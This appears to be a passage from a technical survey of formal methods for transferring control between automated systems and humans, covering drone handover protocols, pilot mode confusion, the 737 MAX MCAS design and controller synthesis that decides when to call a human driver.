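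The model also sets no fixed length for a communication cycle, so it puts no limit in real time on how long a disagreement can last. If a message took at most 20 milliseconds and each computer ran every 50 milliseconds, a disagreement would last at most about 70 milliseconds, and someone could judge whether that was acceptable. Miller and colleagues blamed the lack of such limits for much of the difficulty and suggested using the known period and drift of real clocks.

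Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of quasi-synchronous systems with Uppaal*, took up that suggestion with the same example. They considered computers whose clocks aren't synchronised but, apart from drift and jitter, run at the same rate or at multiples of it. They built software that translates engineers' diagrams of such systems into the input languages of two model checkers, one of which, UPPAAL, can represent real time. In a talk of the same title, Bhattacharyya (2014) said that a system with a shared clock is still considerably faster and easier to verify.

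Another way to use what is known about the clocks is to simplify the model, commonly by assuming that every message takes exactly one step and that no computer runs more than twice between two runs of another. *Soundness of the Quasi-Synchronous Abstraction* (Baudart, Bourke and Pouzet, 2016) proves that this simplification is unsound in general, because the real system can produce runs that the simplified model leaves out, so a proof about the model may miss them. The paper also gives the conditions under which the simplification is sound. For two computers that send messages to each other, the shortest time between runs must be at least twice the longest message delay. The figures above meet this condition, since 50 is more than twice 20, but a delay of 30 milliseconds would not. For three or more computers that all send messages to one another, messages must arrive instantly.

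The dual guidance system has also become a standard example for certification. DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main guidance document for certifying airborne software. In *Formal methods case studies for DO-333*, Cofer and Miller (2014) used a guidance system with two channels to show what evidence can be provided by model checking, theorem proving (constructing a mathematical proof with software) and abstract interpretation (analysing a program with approximate values). According to NASA's project web page, *DO-333 Case Studies*, the report illustrates the evidence and is not a complete certification effort.

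### Passing a drone between ground stations

Rodrigues used NuSMV on a protocol with a similar aim. A drone flies a delivery from the area that one ground station covers into the area of another, and command has to pass between the stations where the two areas overlap. The protocol comes from a 2023 thesis by Gleizielly Alves Ferreira. The station in command is the "commander" and the other is the "partner":

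1. Inside the overlap, the drone asks the partner for a handover.
2. The partner tells the commander about the request.
3. The commander authorises the handover.
4. The drone connects to the partner, which tells the commander.
5. The commander disconnects, and the partner becomes the new commander.

The current holder has to agree to this transfer, whereas in the guidance system the other computer takes the role without that agreement. In both cases, the old holder gives up the role only after the new one has connected.

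Rodrigues built three models in turn. The first covered the drone and both stations in detail, including power, configuration files, keyboard commands and the distance to the delivery point. It ran into state explosion, partly because it kept three separate records of distance. Each record had 100 possible values, so together they multiplied the number of potential states by a million without affecting who is in command.

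This first round exposed two weaknesses in the protocol. Nobody could cancel a handover once it had started, and nothing kept checking that the drone was still in the overlap. The second model left out the hardware and kept six variables, with at most 384 combinations of values. Rodrigues concluded from it that a drone could start a handover, leave the overlap and still complete the transfer. The third model added message timeouts and a continuing check of the drone's position, either of which could cancel the handover. Rodrigues then reported that every requirement had at least one verified formula and that no issues remained.

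The two weaknesses are real, and one can confirm them by reading the models' rules. The formulas are much weaker evidence. For the requirement that the partner becomes the new commander, the first model has two, both reported as verified. In slightly shortened form, they are:

- G (connected ∧ partner connected ∧ commander = 1 ∧ ¬switched → X commander = 2)
- G (connected ∧ partner connected ∧ commander = 1 ∧ ¬switched → X commander = 1)

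The same condition leads to command by station 2 in one formula and by station 1 in the other. Both formulas can be true only if that condition never occurs.

The cause is a small coding error. The drone can connect only after loading its configuration, and the model tracks whether it has done so with a flag that starts as false. The line that should set the flag to true only compares it with true, so the flag stays false. The drone never connects, and neither it nor the stations ever become operational. Most of the first model's formulas begin with "if the drone is operational" or "if the station is operational", so they too hold only because their conditions are never met.

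One clue was a code comment describing a formula as "always true", even with part of it negated. In the formula, if a handover is under way and the drone is operational, then the handover is not off. The original version can't fail, because "under way" and "off" are two values of the same variable. The negated version is also true because the drone is never operational. Checking EF (drone operational) first, to see whether the drone could ever be operational, would have exposed the problem.

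The later models can complete a handover, but many of their formulas, like the traffic-light formula in the same thesis, lack G. They therefore test only the first state, in which the drone is idle and inside the overlap. One such formula in the third model is supposed to show that a drone outside the overlap eventually requests authorisation from the commander. The model has a state for this request, but no move leads to it. The formula still passes because its condition, that the drone is outside the overlap, is false at the start.

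Adding cancellation made some formulas fail, which is reasonable, since a cancelled handover shouldn't end in a transfer. Rodrigues replaced them with narrower ones. Under one original formula, if the commander, station 1, is disconnecting, station 2 eventually takes command. The replacement applies only if the drone is in the overlap at that moment. If the original did fail, then in some run station 1 is disconnecting and station 2 never takes over. The narrower formula excludes that run without establishing who commands the drone in it. The engineers of the guidance system also weakened their rules, but they stated how long each lapse could last and asked whether that was acceptable.

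None of the three models includes a formula requiring exactly one station to be in command. In the second and third, a single variable holds the commander's number, so these models cannot represent two commanders or none. Both stations also share one variable that tracks their progress through the handover. In the first model, the drone keeps its own record of the commander, separate from the shared one, but no formula requires the two to match.

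The third model treats timeouts the same way, as a single true-or-false variable that the drone and both stations can read at once. In practice, a lost message is a problem because one party doesn't know it was lost. If the partner's last message goes missing, the drone has connected to the partner, but the commander is still connected too and nothing prompts it to disconnect. The model would need a separate record for each station, like the two flags in the guidance system, to show whether both stations could then command the drone and for how long.

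## When the human does not know who is in control

A pilot also keeps a mental record of what the automation is doing. Like one guidance computer's copy of the other's flag, this record goes out of date if the automation changes state without the pilot learning of it. A mode is a distinct way an automated system behaves, such as climbing at a fixed rate or holding an altitude. **Mode confusion** occurs when the system is in a different mode from the one its operator thinks it is in. In the worst case, the pilot is wrong about who is flying, the failure that the knowledge operator K can express.

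*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites a 1999 Australian survey of 1,268 pilots. In the survey, 73% said they had accidentally selected a wrong mode, and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

### Running the autopilot beside the pilot's beliefs

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) modeled the autopilot and the pilot's beliefs about it as two state machines that receive the same button presses. A search of all their joint states shows whether the pilot's beliefs can ever differ from the autopilot's state.

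In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed **altitude capture**, the function that ends a climb at the selected altitude. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. This mode had taken over the job of altitude capture, so the autopilot disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The only sign of this was a blank window where the display had shown "ALT". "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

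Rushby's autopilot has two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The pilot's beliefs need only one more, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Arming capture makes this true, and reaching the altitude makes it false. The pilot and the autopilot agree as long as G (expects stop ↔ (armed ∨ levelling off)) holds. The model checker Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

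| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a stop | Aircraft will stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| The pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this flaw when they examined a specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made that change, the search found a new disagreement. If the pilot selects altitude hold during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot still thinks it is armed. Rushby removed this side effect, and the search found a third disagreement. A pilot who presses the capture button a second time expects to cancel the capture, but an autopilot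 that is levelling off continues it. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button while levelling off, and the search ended with seven states and no errors.

That last repair is weaker than it looks because, in the code, the new condition blocks the button's effect on the pilot's belief as well as on the autopilot, so the modelled pilot somehow knows that the press did nothing. If the belief still changed with every press, the search would fail again, because the pilot would think the capture was cancelled and the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby chose this repair for simplicity and said that the best one wasn't obvious.

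The model can also represent a forgetful pilot with a rule that flips the pilot's belief at any moment. Rushby added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot consult it before every action. The search checked for disagreement only immediately after the pilot's actions, and found none. A pilot who wrongly remembers arming capture and takes no action will still climb through the altitude.

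Rushby didn't know whether the model matched the real MD-88 autopilot and presented it only as an illustration of the method.

### Searching the logic for likely sources of confusion

Other researchers leave out the pilot's beliefs and search the automation for features that have confused pilots before. In the late 1990s, Ricky Butler and colleagues from NASA Langley and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins did this for a flight guidance system's mode logic, which selects the control law that steers the aircraft. They used the theorem prover PVS to try to prove that the logic had no such features, and studied where the proofs failed. Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, repeated the analysis with three model checkers. Their model had 242 states, with 14 possible events in each.

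| Possible source of confusion | Formula that rules it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A button has different effects at different times | AG ((mode off ∧ press) → AX mode on), and the reverse | True for the vertical speed button |
| The system ignores a crew input | AG (crew input → mode change) | False |
| The mode changes without a crew input | AG (¬crew input → ¬mode change) | False |

Lüttgen and Carreno expected the two failures. After each counterexample, they added its cause to a list of known exceptions and reran the check, until the formula held for every case not on the list. Each full search took under two seconds, whereas the PVS proofs had needed human guidance. The model checkers also showed that the PVS analysis had wrongly listed some situations as sources of confusion.

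Joshi and colleagues used the same loop on a more detailed specification. They began with nineteen known ways of entering roll mode, a default mode that pilots never select directly, and finished with twenty-one. Even people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all.

Joshi and colleagues also found a hidden mode, meaning a difference in behaviour that the display doesn't reveal. Pressing the flight director switch may or may not turn off the mode display, depending partly on whether the copilot's flight director is on. The pilot can check that only by looking at the copilot's screen. They thought this one was probably harmless.

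Most entries on such lists are harmless, and some are desirable. If the automation never changed mode by itself, it would lose much of its value. Pilots and human factors experts therefore have to review the lists and decide which entries matter.

Joshi and colleagues also proved that any two states with different modes produce different displays. They needed PVS for this because CTL can't compare two arbitrary states that may have no connection in time. The proof assumes that pilots read the display.

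### Hidden transitions and dead transitions

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, looked for a method between these two, with a place for the pilot's knowledge but no theory of how pilots think. Mercier and colleagues' Petri net for degrees of authority used one token for the joint state of both parties. This one uses two tokens, one for the autopilot's actual state and one for the state that the pilot has been told about or has commanded. In the simplest pattern, both tokens start in state S1:

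1. Transition T2 is a change that both parties know about, either because the pilot commands it or because the pilot notices it. It needs both tokens in S1 and moves both to S2.
2. Transition T1 is an automatic change that the pilot doesn't notice. It moves only the autopilot's token to S2.
3. After T1, the pilot's token is still in S1 but the autopilot's is not. T2 needs both, so it can never occur again. It is a **dead transition**.

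A reader can see the conflict without step 3 because the two tokens are in different states. But the software treats "the autopilot is in S2" and "the pilot thinks it is in S1" as unrelated places in the net. To find mismatches directly, it would need a list of every inconsistent pair, which Pizziol and colleagues consider hardly possible. It can find dead transitions without such a list.

In one variant, the pilot changes the state and the autopilot changes it back without the pilot noticing. In the other, the pilot changes one setting and unknowingly changes a second.

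An earlier paper by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, *What the heck is it doing?*, applied the idea to the MD-88 case. The transition to altitude hold can occur only if capture is armed or the levelling-off mode is active. By the time the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet, capture is disarmed and the levelling-off mode is no longer active, so the transition can't occur.

The paper's second case happened by accident in July 2011, during a test of an experimental helicopter drone called Ressac. The drone was flying itself to its first waypoint when rain began, and the safety pilot took over with a switch that cut out the automation. While trying to land, the pilot happened to fly over the waypoint. The drone's software recorded the first leg as complete, but under the operators' procedure it was still unfinished. When the rain stopped and the drone resumed its plan, it headed for the second waypoint.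 The team expected it to go to the first, took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic. The software also had no record that a human had taken control, because it could not detect the position of the safety pilot's switch.

The method depends on someone deciding in advance which changes pilots will miss. In the autopilot that Pizziol and colleagues built for their experiment, one automatic change turned the vertical speed reading red, and they assumed pilots wouldn't notice. If they had assumed the opposite, the pilot's token in the model would have moved too and the conflict would have disappeared. They also say the method may miss some conflicts.

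### Ten pilots in a simulator

The analysis of the experimental autopilot found three transitions that were certain to cause a conflict. Pizziol and colleagues put all three into a 15-minute flight in a motion simulator and recruited ten general aviation pilots with 55 to 12,000 hours of experience.

These pilots were unusually well prepared. They knew the experiment's purpose, took a 20-minute tutorial on the autopilot, and then each had to recite its logic correctly at least twice. They then trained for an hour in a simulator, where the researchers triggered the critical situations and the pilots had to explain and recover from them.

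| What the pilot had asked for | What the autopilot did | Faced it | Noticed | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level off below oncoming traffic soon after take-off | Climbed at 1,000 feet a minute, because the speed was within 5 knots of the limit | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Climb to 11,000 feet and stop | Disconnected just below that altitude, because a jet stream pushed the speed over the limit | 10 | 10 | 7 |
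| Descend to 5,000 feet | Levelled off early, because the speed called for a climb but the target was below | 9 | 8 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the first conflict by slowing down, and another never flew fast enough to trigger the third.

The counts in the table come from the results for individual pilots, where "noticed" is based on what each pilot said or did in flight. According to the paper's abstract, eight pilots missed the first conflict and every participant noticed the third. The first figure matches the debriefing, in which all eight pilots who flew too high said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the altitude. The second differs from the individual results, in which one pilot didn't notice the third conflict.

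In the second conflict, the overspeed alarm suppressed the alarm for the autopilot's disconnection. The pilots noticed anyway, because they were watching the altimeter as they neared 11,000 feet. They only had to press the autopilot button, but their first relevant action took between 3 and 37 seconds. Reacting quickly did not guarantee success, since two of the three pilots who failed had reacted within nine seconds.

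In the third conflict, most pilots saw that something was wrong, but only one reported understanding it. The others said the autopilot had failed, although it was following rules they had recited earlier that day.

The results from ten pilots show that pilots can fail to resolve these conflicts even when they have just been trained to handle them. The researchers set out to test this, and counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some pilots failed to solve a conflict that occurred. The sample is much too small to estimate how often pilots fail. Eight failures in nine attempts give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 52% to nearly 100%, and three in ten give one of about 7% to 65%. These intervals also assume a random sample, but the participants were volunteers from one campus who were more used to light aircraft than to airliners.

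Comparisons between the three conflicts are also shaky. The pilots' success differed significantly between them (p < 0.05), but every pilot met them in the same order, and the first came during the busy minutes after take-off. The experiment also had no comparison case, such as an automatic change that was harmless according to the Petri net, so it can't show that dead transitions predict trouble any better than a list of everything the autopilot does by itself.

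### Adding the pilot's task and the pilot's mistakes

All of these methods find states in which a person could be confused, but they don't show what happens next. Task models add the person's behaviour, so that a model checker can search for the accident itself. Bolton and colleagues developed one called the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM). It breaks a goal into activities and then into single actions, with conditions for when each activity may take place. Software translates this into the model checker's input language, so that it can be checked together with models of the machine and its surroundings. The basic version contains only **normative** behaviour, which is what a person does when following the procedure correctly.

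In one example, a driver with cruise control approaches a lane where traffic merges, followed by a traffic light. The property to prove was that the car is never at the intersection, moving, while the light is red. The checker found a run that violates it:

1. The driver reaches the desired speed and turns on cruise control.
2. Another car merges, and the driver accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed.
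3. The light turns red, and the driver lifts off the accelerator.
4. The car slows to the cruise speed, holds it and runs the light.

Each of the driver's actions follows the task model. Pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control without turning it off, so releasing the pedal gave control of the speed back to the machine. A real driver would probably brake on noticing that the car wasn't slowing enough, so the result shows a gap in the procedure and doesn't predict how often drivers would run the light.

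Bolton and colleagues add mistakes in two ways, without guessing which ones matter. One method lets the person get any action in the task wrong, for example by leaving it out or repeating it. The other lets the person misapply the conditions for starting or ending an activity, which imitates slips of attention. The two methods exposed problems in models of a radiation therapy machine and a pain-relief pump.

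This approach requires a larger model. In their 2013 review, Bolton and colleagues wrote that task models scaled less well than models of an interface alone, because they have to include much more of the system. Generated mistakes made scaling worse, so the analyst had to set a maximum number per run. A proof with a maximum of two mistakes doesn't cover a person who makes three. The mistakes also have no modelled cause, so the analysis can't show whether a better display would prevent them.

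Combining model checking with simulation can ease the size problem, since simulation covers fewer cases but can handle more detail. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) applied this combination to automation surprises in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, after their pilots failed to overcome an automatic system called MCAS. *Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) analyses the original design by comparing a state machine for the MAX with one for its predecessor, the 737NG.

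Both describe the electric motor that moves the horizontal stabiliser. On the NG, a pilot can stop the motor by moving the control column far enough against the motor's movement, whichever system commanded that movement. For nose-down movement, this rule can be written as AG ((nose-down ∧ pull) → AX stopped).

The MAX had new engines that tended to push its nose up. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS was meant to make it handle like the NG. When a pilot flying by hand approached a stall, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down. A pilot in that situation is pulling back on the column, which would have stopped the motor and kept MCAS from lowering the nose. The designers therefore disabled the column's cut-off whenever MCAS commanded nose-down movement. This makes the NG's rule false for the MAX, as shown by a counterexample in which MCAS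 starts the motor, the pilot pulls back, and the motor keeps running.

| Property | 737NG | Original 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling back stops nose-down movement | Always | Not if MCAS commanded it |
| Pushing forward stops nose-up movement | Always | Always |
| The pilot can tell in advance whether the column will stop the motor | Yes | No, because no display shows which system is commanding it |
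| The pilots can turn off the electric motor with a cutout switch | Yes | Yes |

Barshi and colleagues describe the MAX as non-deterministic from the pilot's point of view because the same action in what looks like the same situation has different results. A display naming the active system would fix that, but not the asymmetry between pulling and pushing, which they expect to confuse pilots in any case.

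The last row of the table matters for any attempt to prove that humans can take over. The formula ⟨⟨pilots⟩⟩F stopped was true of the MAX throughout, because the crew could always use the cutout switches. But after the control that worked on the NG had failed, they had to realise that they needed to use those switches.

The pilots could also stop the motor too late to recover the aircraft. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, and the original design put no limit on the number of activations. Repeated activations could add up until the pilots were no longer strong enough to pull out of the dive with the column or the hand-operated trim wheels. No alert indicated when the aircraft had reached that point. A guarantee that the pilots can stop the motor therefore does not ensure that they can recover the aircraft. After the accidents, the redesigned system allowed only one activation.

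The state machines contain no forces or stabiliser angles, so comparing them wouldn't reveal this last problem. The analysis also came after the accidents, when everyone knew where to look. The changed rule for the column is simple enough that a comparison before the first flight could have found it. But it would have been one of several differences between the two aircraft, and someone would have had to recognise it as the dangerous one.

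### Nobody has a validated model of the pilot's beliefs

The main objection to this research is that it relies on guesses about what pilots think. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for them to run. A state machine has none of these faults, so it may not match a pilot's actual mental model. Pizziol and colleagues consider the need for assumptions about mental models a strong limit on Rushby's approach.

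Rushby replies that a plausible pilot is enough for the aim of finding bad designs. If the autopilot can depart from what anyone would expect from the training material, the design is worth reexamining, whatever a particular pilot believes. This is convincing when the search finds a disagreement, but a search that finds none shows only that one imagined pilot would not be surprised, and that pilot may have been adjusted to fit, as happened with the capture button.

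The 737 MAX comparison uses the previous aircraft as the pilot's mental model, which avoids some of the guesswork. Rushby had suggested the same thing for pilots moving between Airbus types. This is reasonable for a crew with years on the old aircraft and little training on the differences, and it requires no psychology, but it doesn't help with a new kind of machine.

Lüttgen and Carreno avoided the objection by leaving beliefs out, but their approach produces lists that only experts can sort. In using tokens, Pizziol and colleagues still assumed that a pilot who notices a change understands it. But most of the pilots noticed the third conflict in their study and misread it as a failure. They proposed adding a third possibility to the model, in which the pilot sees the signal but draws the wrong conclusion.

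Researchers also compute the smallest set of beliefs that would keep a pilot from being surprised, rather than asking what pilots actually believe, and use it as a specification for the display and the training. Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani devised a procedure that merges the machine's states as far as possible without creating a mismatch between what the pilot expects and what the machine does, and later work automated it. If the smallest set of beliefs is still large, the machine may be too complicated to operate reliably.

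This replaces a guess about what pilots believe with a testable claim about what they can learn and remember. There is some reason to doubt the claim. Denis Javaux modelled how pilots' knowledge of rarely used rules fades, and found that this can lead to mode confusion in unusual conditions. In the simulator experiment, the knowledge had no time to fade, yet all but one of the pilots failed to explain what the autopilot did during the descent.

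## Computing when control should pass to the human

Some pilots in the simulator study were slow to react when the autopilot disconnected. Designers can have the system warn pilots earlier if they know in advance which situations the automation can't handle. Synthesis can find those situations, because when an algorithm can't build a controller that meets a specification, it can also show why.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. The specification lists what the controller must guarantee if the surroundings meet certain assumptions. The specification is **unrealisable** if the surroundings have a **counterstrategy**, a way to meet the assumptions and still break the guarantee whatever the controller does. Deciding whether an LTL specification is realisable can take doubly exponential time, so some tools accept only a fragment called GR(1),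 which covers starting states, permitted moves and goals to reach again and again.

Suppose a delivery robot may enter a lift only when the door is open, G (¬open → ¬enter), and must keep entering it, G F enter. The only assumption about the door is that it is closed infinitely often, G F ¬open. This specification is unrealisable because the door could stay closed forever.

### Calling the driver in time

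Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, proposed handing such situations to a human. They started from a US regulator's description of cars that drive themselves but expect the driver to take over occasionally, with a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". From this they derived four criteria:

- **Monitoring**: the decision to call the driver depends only on what the controller has observed so far.
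- **Minimal intervention**: the controller calls the driver only when necessary, as measured by a cost that combines the risk of failure with the driver's time in control.
- **Prescience**: the call comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the driver's response time.
- **Conditional correctness**: the controller operates correctly until the call and for T − 1 steps after it.

The driver can also take over from the automation at any time, for example by pressing a pedal. The automation can't override the driver, because Li and colleagues considered that unsafe given how hard it is to model the surroundings fully.

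Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Try to synthesise a fully autonomous controller. If this succeeds, the car doesn't need the driver.
2. Otherwise, compute a counterstrategy and draw a graph of every way the game can go when the surroundings follow it.
3. Mark the failures. These are states where the controller has no legal move left, and loops in which the surroundings can keep it from a goal forever.
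4. Delete the failures and every state within T − 1 steps of one, since a call from there would come too late.
5. Find the cheapest set of moves by the surroundings that cuts every remaining path towards a failure. This is a minimum cut, a standard problem in graph theory.
6. Synthesise a controller that is correct as long as the surroundings never make those moves, and add a monitor that calls the driver if they do.

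The paper minimizes a score that is 1 for a move straight into a failure and lower for any other move. Among those other moves, the score rises with the distance from failure, because an early call to take over keeps the driver in control for longer. It falls if the surroundings have many other possible moves, which the paper treats as equally likely. The result is minimal only by this score, which includes a penalty that the designer chooses.

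In the driving example, car A must keep car B in view on a road divided into numbered squares. Car C can block the view, so no autonomous controller can guarantee success. With T = 1, the algorithm found three moves to watch for, all from the starting position with A on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1. The monitor calls the driver if B moves to 8 and C to 5, or if B stays on 6 and C moves to 3 or 5. The call comes at least one step before A could lose sight of B.

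The warning time depends on the length of a step. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so T = 1 is enough for the slowest drivers only if each step lasts at least 2.5 seconds. With half-second steps, T would have to be at least 5. The reaction times come from a 1982 study of responses to road stimuli, so they presumably describe people who were already driving. The theorem also assumes that every failure is at least T steps from the start, which is harder to satisfy for slower drivers, who need a larger T.

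The proof doesn't cover what the driver does after taking over. In the model, the human has the same inputs and outputs as the automatic controller, so a counterstrategy that defeats every controller with those inputs and outputs also defeats the human. The driver can do better only if they have something the model leaves out, such as a view past the car in front, or if the other cars don't follow the counterstrategy.

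The new assumptions can also make the specification vacuously true. Li and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a specification that has the same formulas as the lift example, but with variables x and y. In terms of the lift, the algorithm adds the assumption that the door is never closed at the next step, which contradicts the original assumption that it is closed again and again. A controller that never enters the lift would therefore count as correct, and the monitor would call a human as soon as the door closed, however briefly. Checking that all the assumptions are consistent would catch this.

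The paper only sketches how control should return to the car. The monitor could keep running after the driver takes over and signal when the car reaches a state the automatic controller can handle. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a dissertation that includes this work, still listed closer integration of operator models as a future plan.

### An operator described by probabilities

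That method models the driver using only T. Other researchers model the human as an adversary, a collaborator or an agent with uncertain behaviour, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) compared uncertain and adversarial operators on the same problem. The journal version is *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016).

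Their drone photographs targets at six waypoints joined by roads. The drone mostly flies itself while the operator aims the camera, and if an image is poor, the operator tells it to circle again. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses the next road. The model is a **Markov decision process**, a transition system in which the controller chooses an action and chance determines the result. The operator's behaviour is entirely a matter of chance:

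- The workload is low or high with equal probability.
- In the baseline, an image is good with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload.
- After ten camera tasks, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by 0.7.
- The operator picks each road with a fixed probability.

The combined model of drone and operator has about 60,000 states. The synthesis tool PRISM searches for a flight plan that minimises both the expected mission time and the expected number of visits to restricted zones, where the drone may be in danger. For a mission to three waypoints, the fastest plan took about 400 time units with 0.75 expected visits, while avoiding the zones entirely took at least 1,040 time units. PRISM plots the best available compromises between the two, and the operator chooses one.

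The operator's choice of roads affected the results most, and fatigue seemed to matter least. The timings help explain this. Flying a road segment takes 60 time units and flying one circle takes 10. Once fatigue sets in, it adds only about half a circle per waypoint, or five time units.

The adversarial version assigns no probabilities to the operator's choices of road, and the plan has to work even for the worst ones. A worst-case operator could send the drone round a loop forever, so Feng and colleagues added a probability that the operator delegates the choice to the drone. Without any delegation, the expected time rose to about 3,500 units. More delegation made missions faster, but this follows from the game's assumption that an operator who chooses a road will pick the worst one for the mission, so it isn't evidence that real operators should intervene less.

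In a compromise between the two versions, the designer specifies a range of probabilities for the operator's choices, and the plan's guarantee holds while those probabilities stay within the range. A wider range makes the plan more robust but slower.

Feng and colleagues call their parameters fictional, though they chose them to match trends in human factors research. Their method also solves a different problem from Li's. The designer decides in advance which choices belong to the operator, and the algorithm plans the drone's route around those choices.

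A similar random model of the human works for systems that blend commands. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) combine the human's and the machine's commands into one input to the robot. Control never passes between human and machine in such a system, so the designer must decide how much weight to give each one's commands.

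### Switching when it is worth the cost

Research on adjustable autonomy treats the transfer of control as a tradeoff between benefits and drawbacks. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines a **transfer-of-control strategy** as a planned sequence of transfers and changes to the agent's commitments to its team. For example, the strategy H(5)A asks the human, waits five time units for an answer and then lets the agent decide. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. Because it can take the decision back, it can ask people even when they may not reply.

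Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, suggest using such strategies to govern when LLM agents act, ask or return control. But H(5)A gives the agent authority if the human does not respond, much as level 6 automation does. A designer who wants G (act → approved) has to exclude that strategy, however high its expected utility.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, and again in *Flip-Team* (2026), treat the human as a collaborator and derive a threshold for switching. While the machine is in control, the rule compares three options using four quantities:

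- *d* is the extra future cost if the machine stays in control instead of the human.
- *h* is the cost of a takeover to the human, such as the effort of switching attention.
- *a* is the cost to the machine of requesting a handover.
- *p* is the probability that the human gets control by overriding without such a request.

Compared with leaving the machine in control, an override saves *pd* − *h* on average, and an agreed handover saves *d* − *h* − *a*. The override is therefore better than leaving the machine in control if *d* is above *h*/*p*, and better than an agreed handover if *d* is below *a*/(1 − *p*). Both conditions can hold only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*).

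If *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. With *p* at 0.75, an override is best when *d* is between 0.4 and 0.8:

| *d* | An override saves | An agreed handover saves | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.075 | −0.2 | Leave the machine in control |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Override |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Agreed handover |

Control returns to the machine only if both parties ask for it. Asking is worthwhile if the cost under machine control would be lower than under human control by more than *h* + *a*.

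When *p* is below the threshold, the printed rule sometimes leaves the machine in control even though an agreed handover would have a lower cost. With *p* at 0.5, the rule leaves the machine in control whenever *d* is below 0.6, but an agreed handover has a cost of only 0.5. When *d* is 0.55, an agreed handover would therefore lower the cost by 0.05. The proof does not compare an agreed handover with leaving the machine in control.

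The two papers also define *p* differently. In *Principled Authority Switching*, it is the human's propensity to override, while in *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds. If *p* is low because the human is inattentive, an alert might help, but if it is low because the takeover button works only three times in four, the button needs repair. If the button always works, the rule reduces to taking over when *d* is above *h*.

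Banik and Hovakimyan estimate the human's propensity by counting how often the human overrides the machine when it is in control and hasn't asked for help. This measure confuses willingness to intervene with the need to intervene. An attentive operator who sees no reason to intervene would get a low score, and the paper's guideline would be to alert that operator.

In a simulation of a drone descending to a target altitude, the rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human was always in control and 45.6 when the machine was. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simpler rule that switched control according to the drone's distance from its target state had a cost of 55.3, higher than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout.

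The simulated human was a second automatic controller with different settings. Control switched an average of 1.8 times in each three-second run. A person with a reaction time of 1 to 2.5 seconds could hardly have kept up.

In a lane-keeping simulation, *Flip-Team* reduced a bound on the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control. Leaving the human in control throughout reduced it by 17.64%, so switching added only about one percentage point.

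At best, these methods find the lowest-cost policy for a given set of costs and probabilities. They don't prove that a vehicle stays in its lane or avoids an obstacle, because they treat a failure as one of the costs to be added up. If the designer sets that cost too low, the lowest-cost policy may allow the failure.

### Sending an impossible command back

A machine may also need to return a decision to the human before it starts, if it can't do what the human asked. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use an LLM to translate an operator's instructions into signal temporal logic, which resembles MTL but describes continuous quantities such as position. A filter splits the formula into parts and computes the set of all starting states from which the vehicle could satisfy each part. If the vehicle's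 actual state is missing from any of these sets, the system rejects the mission. The LLM then outputs an explanation of the problem and prompts the operator to change the command.

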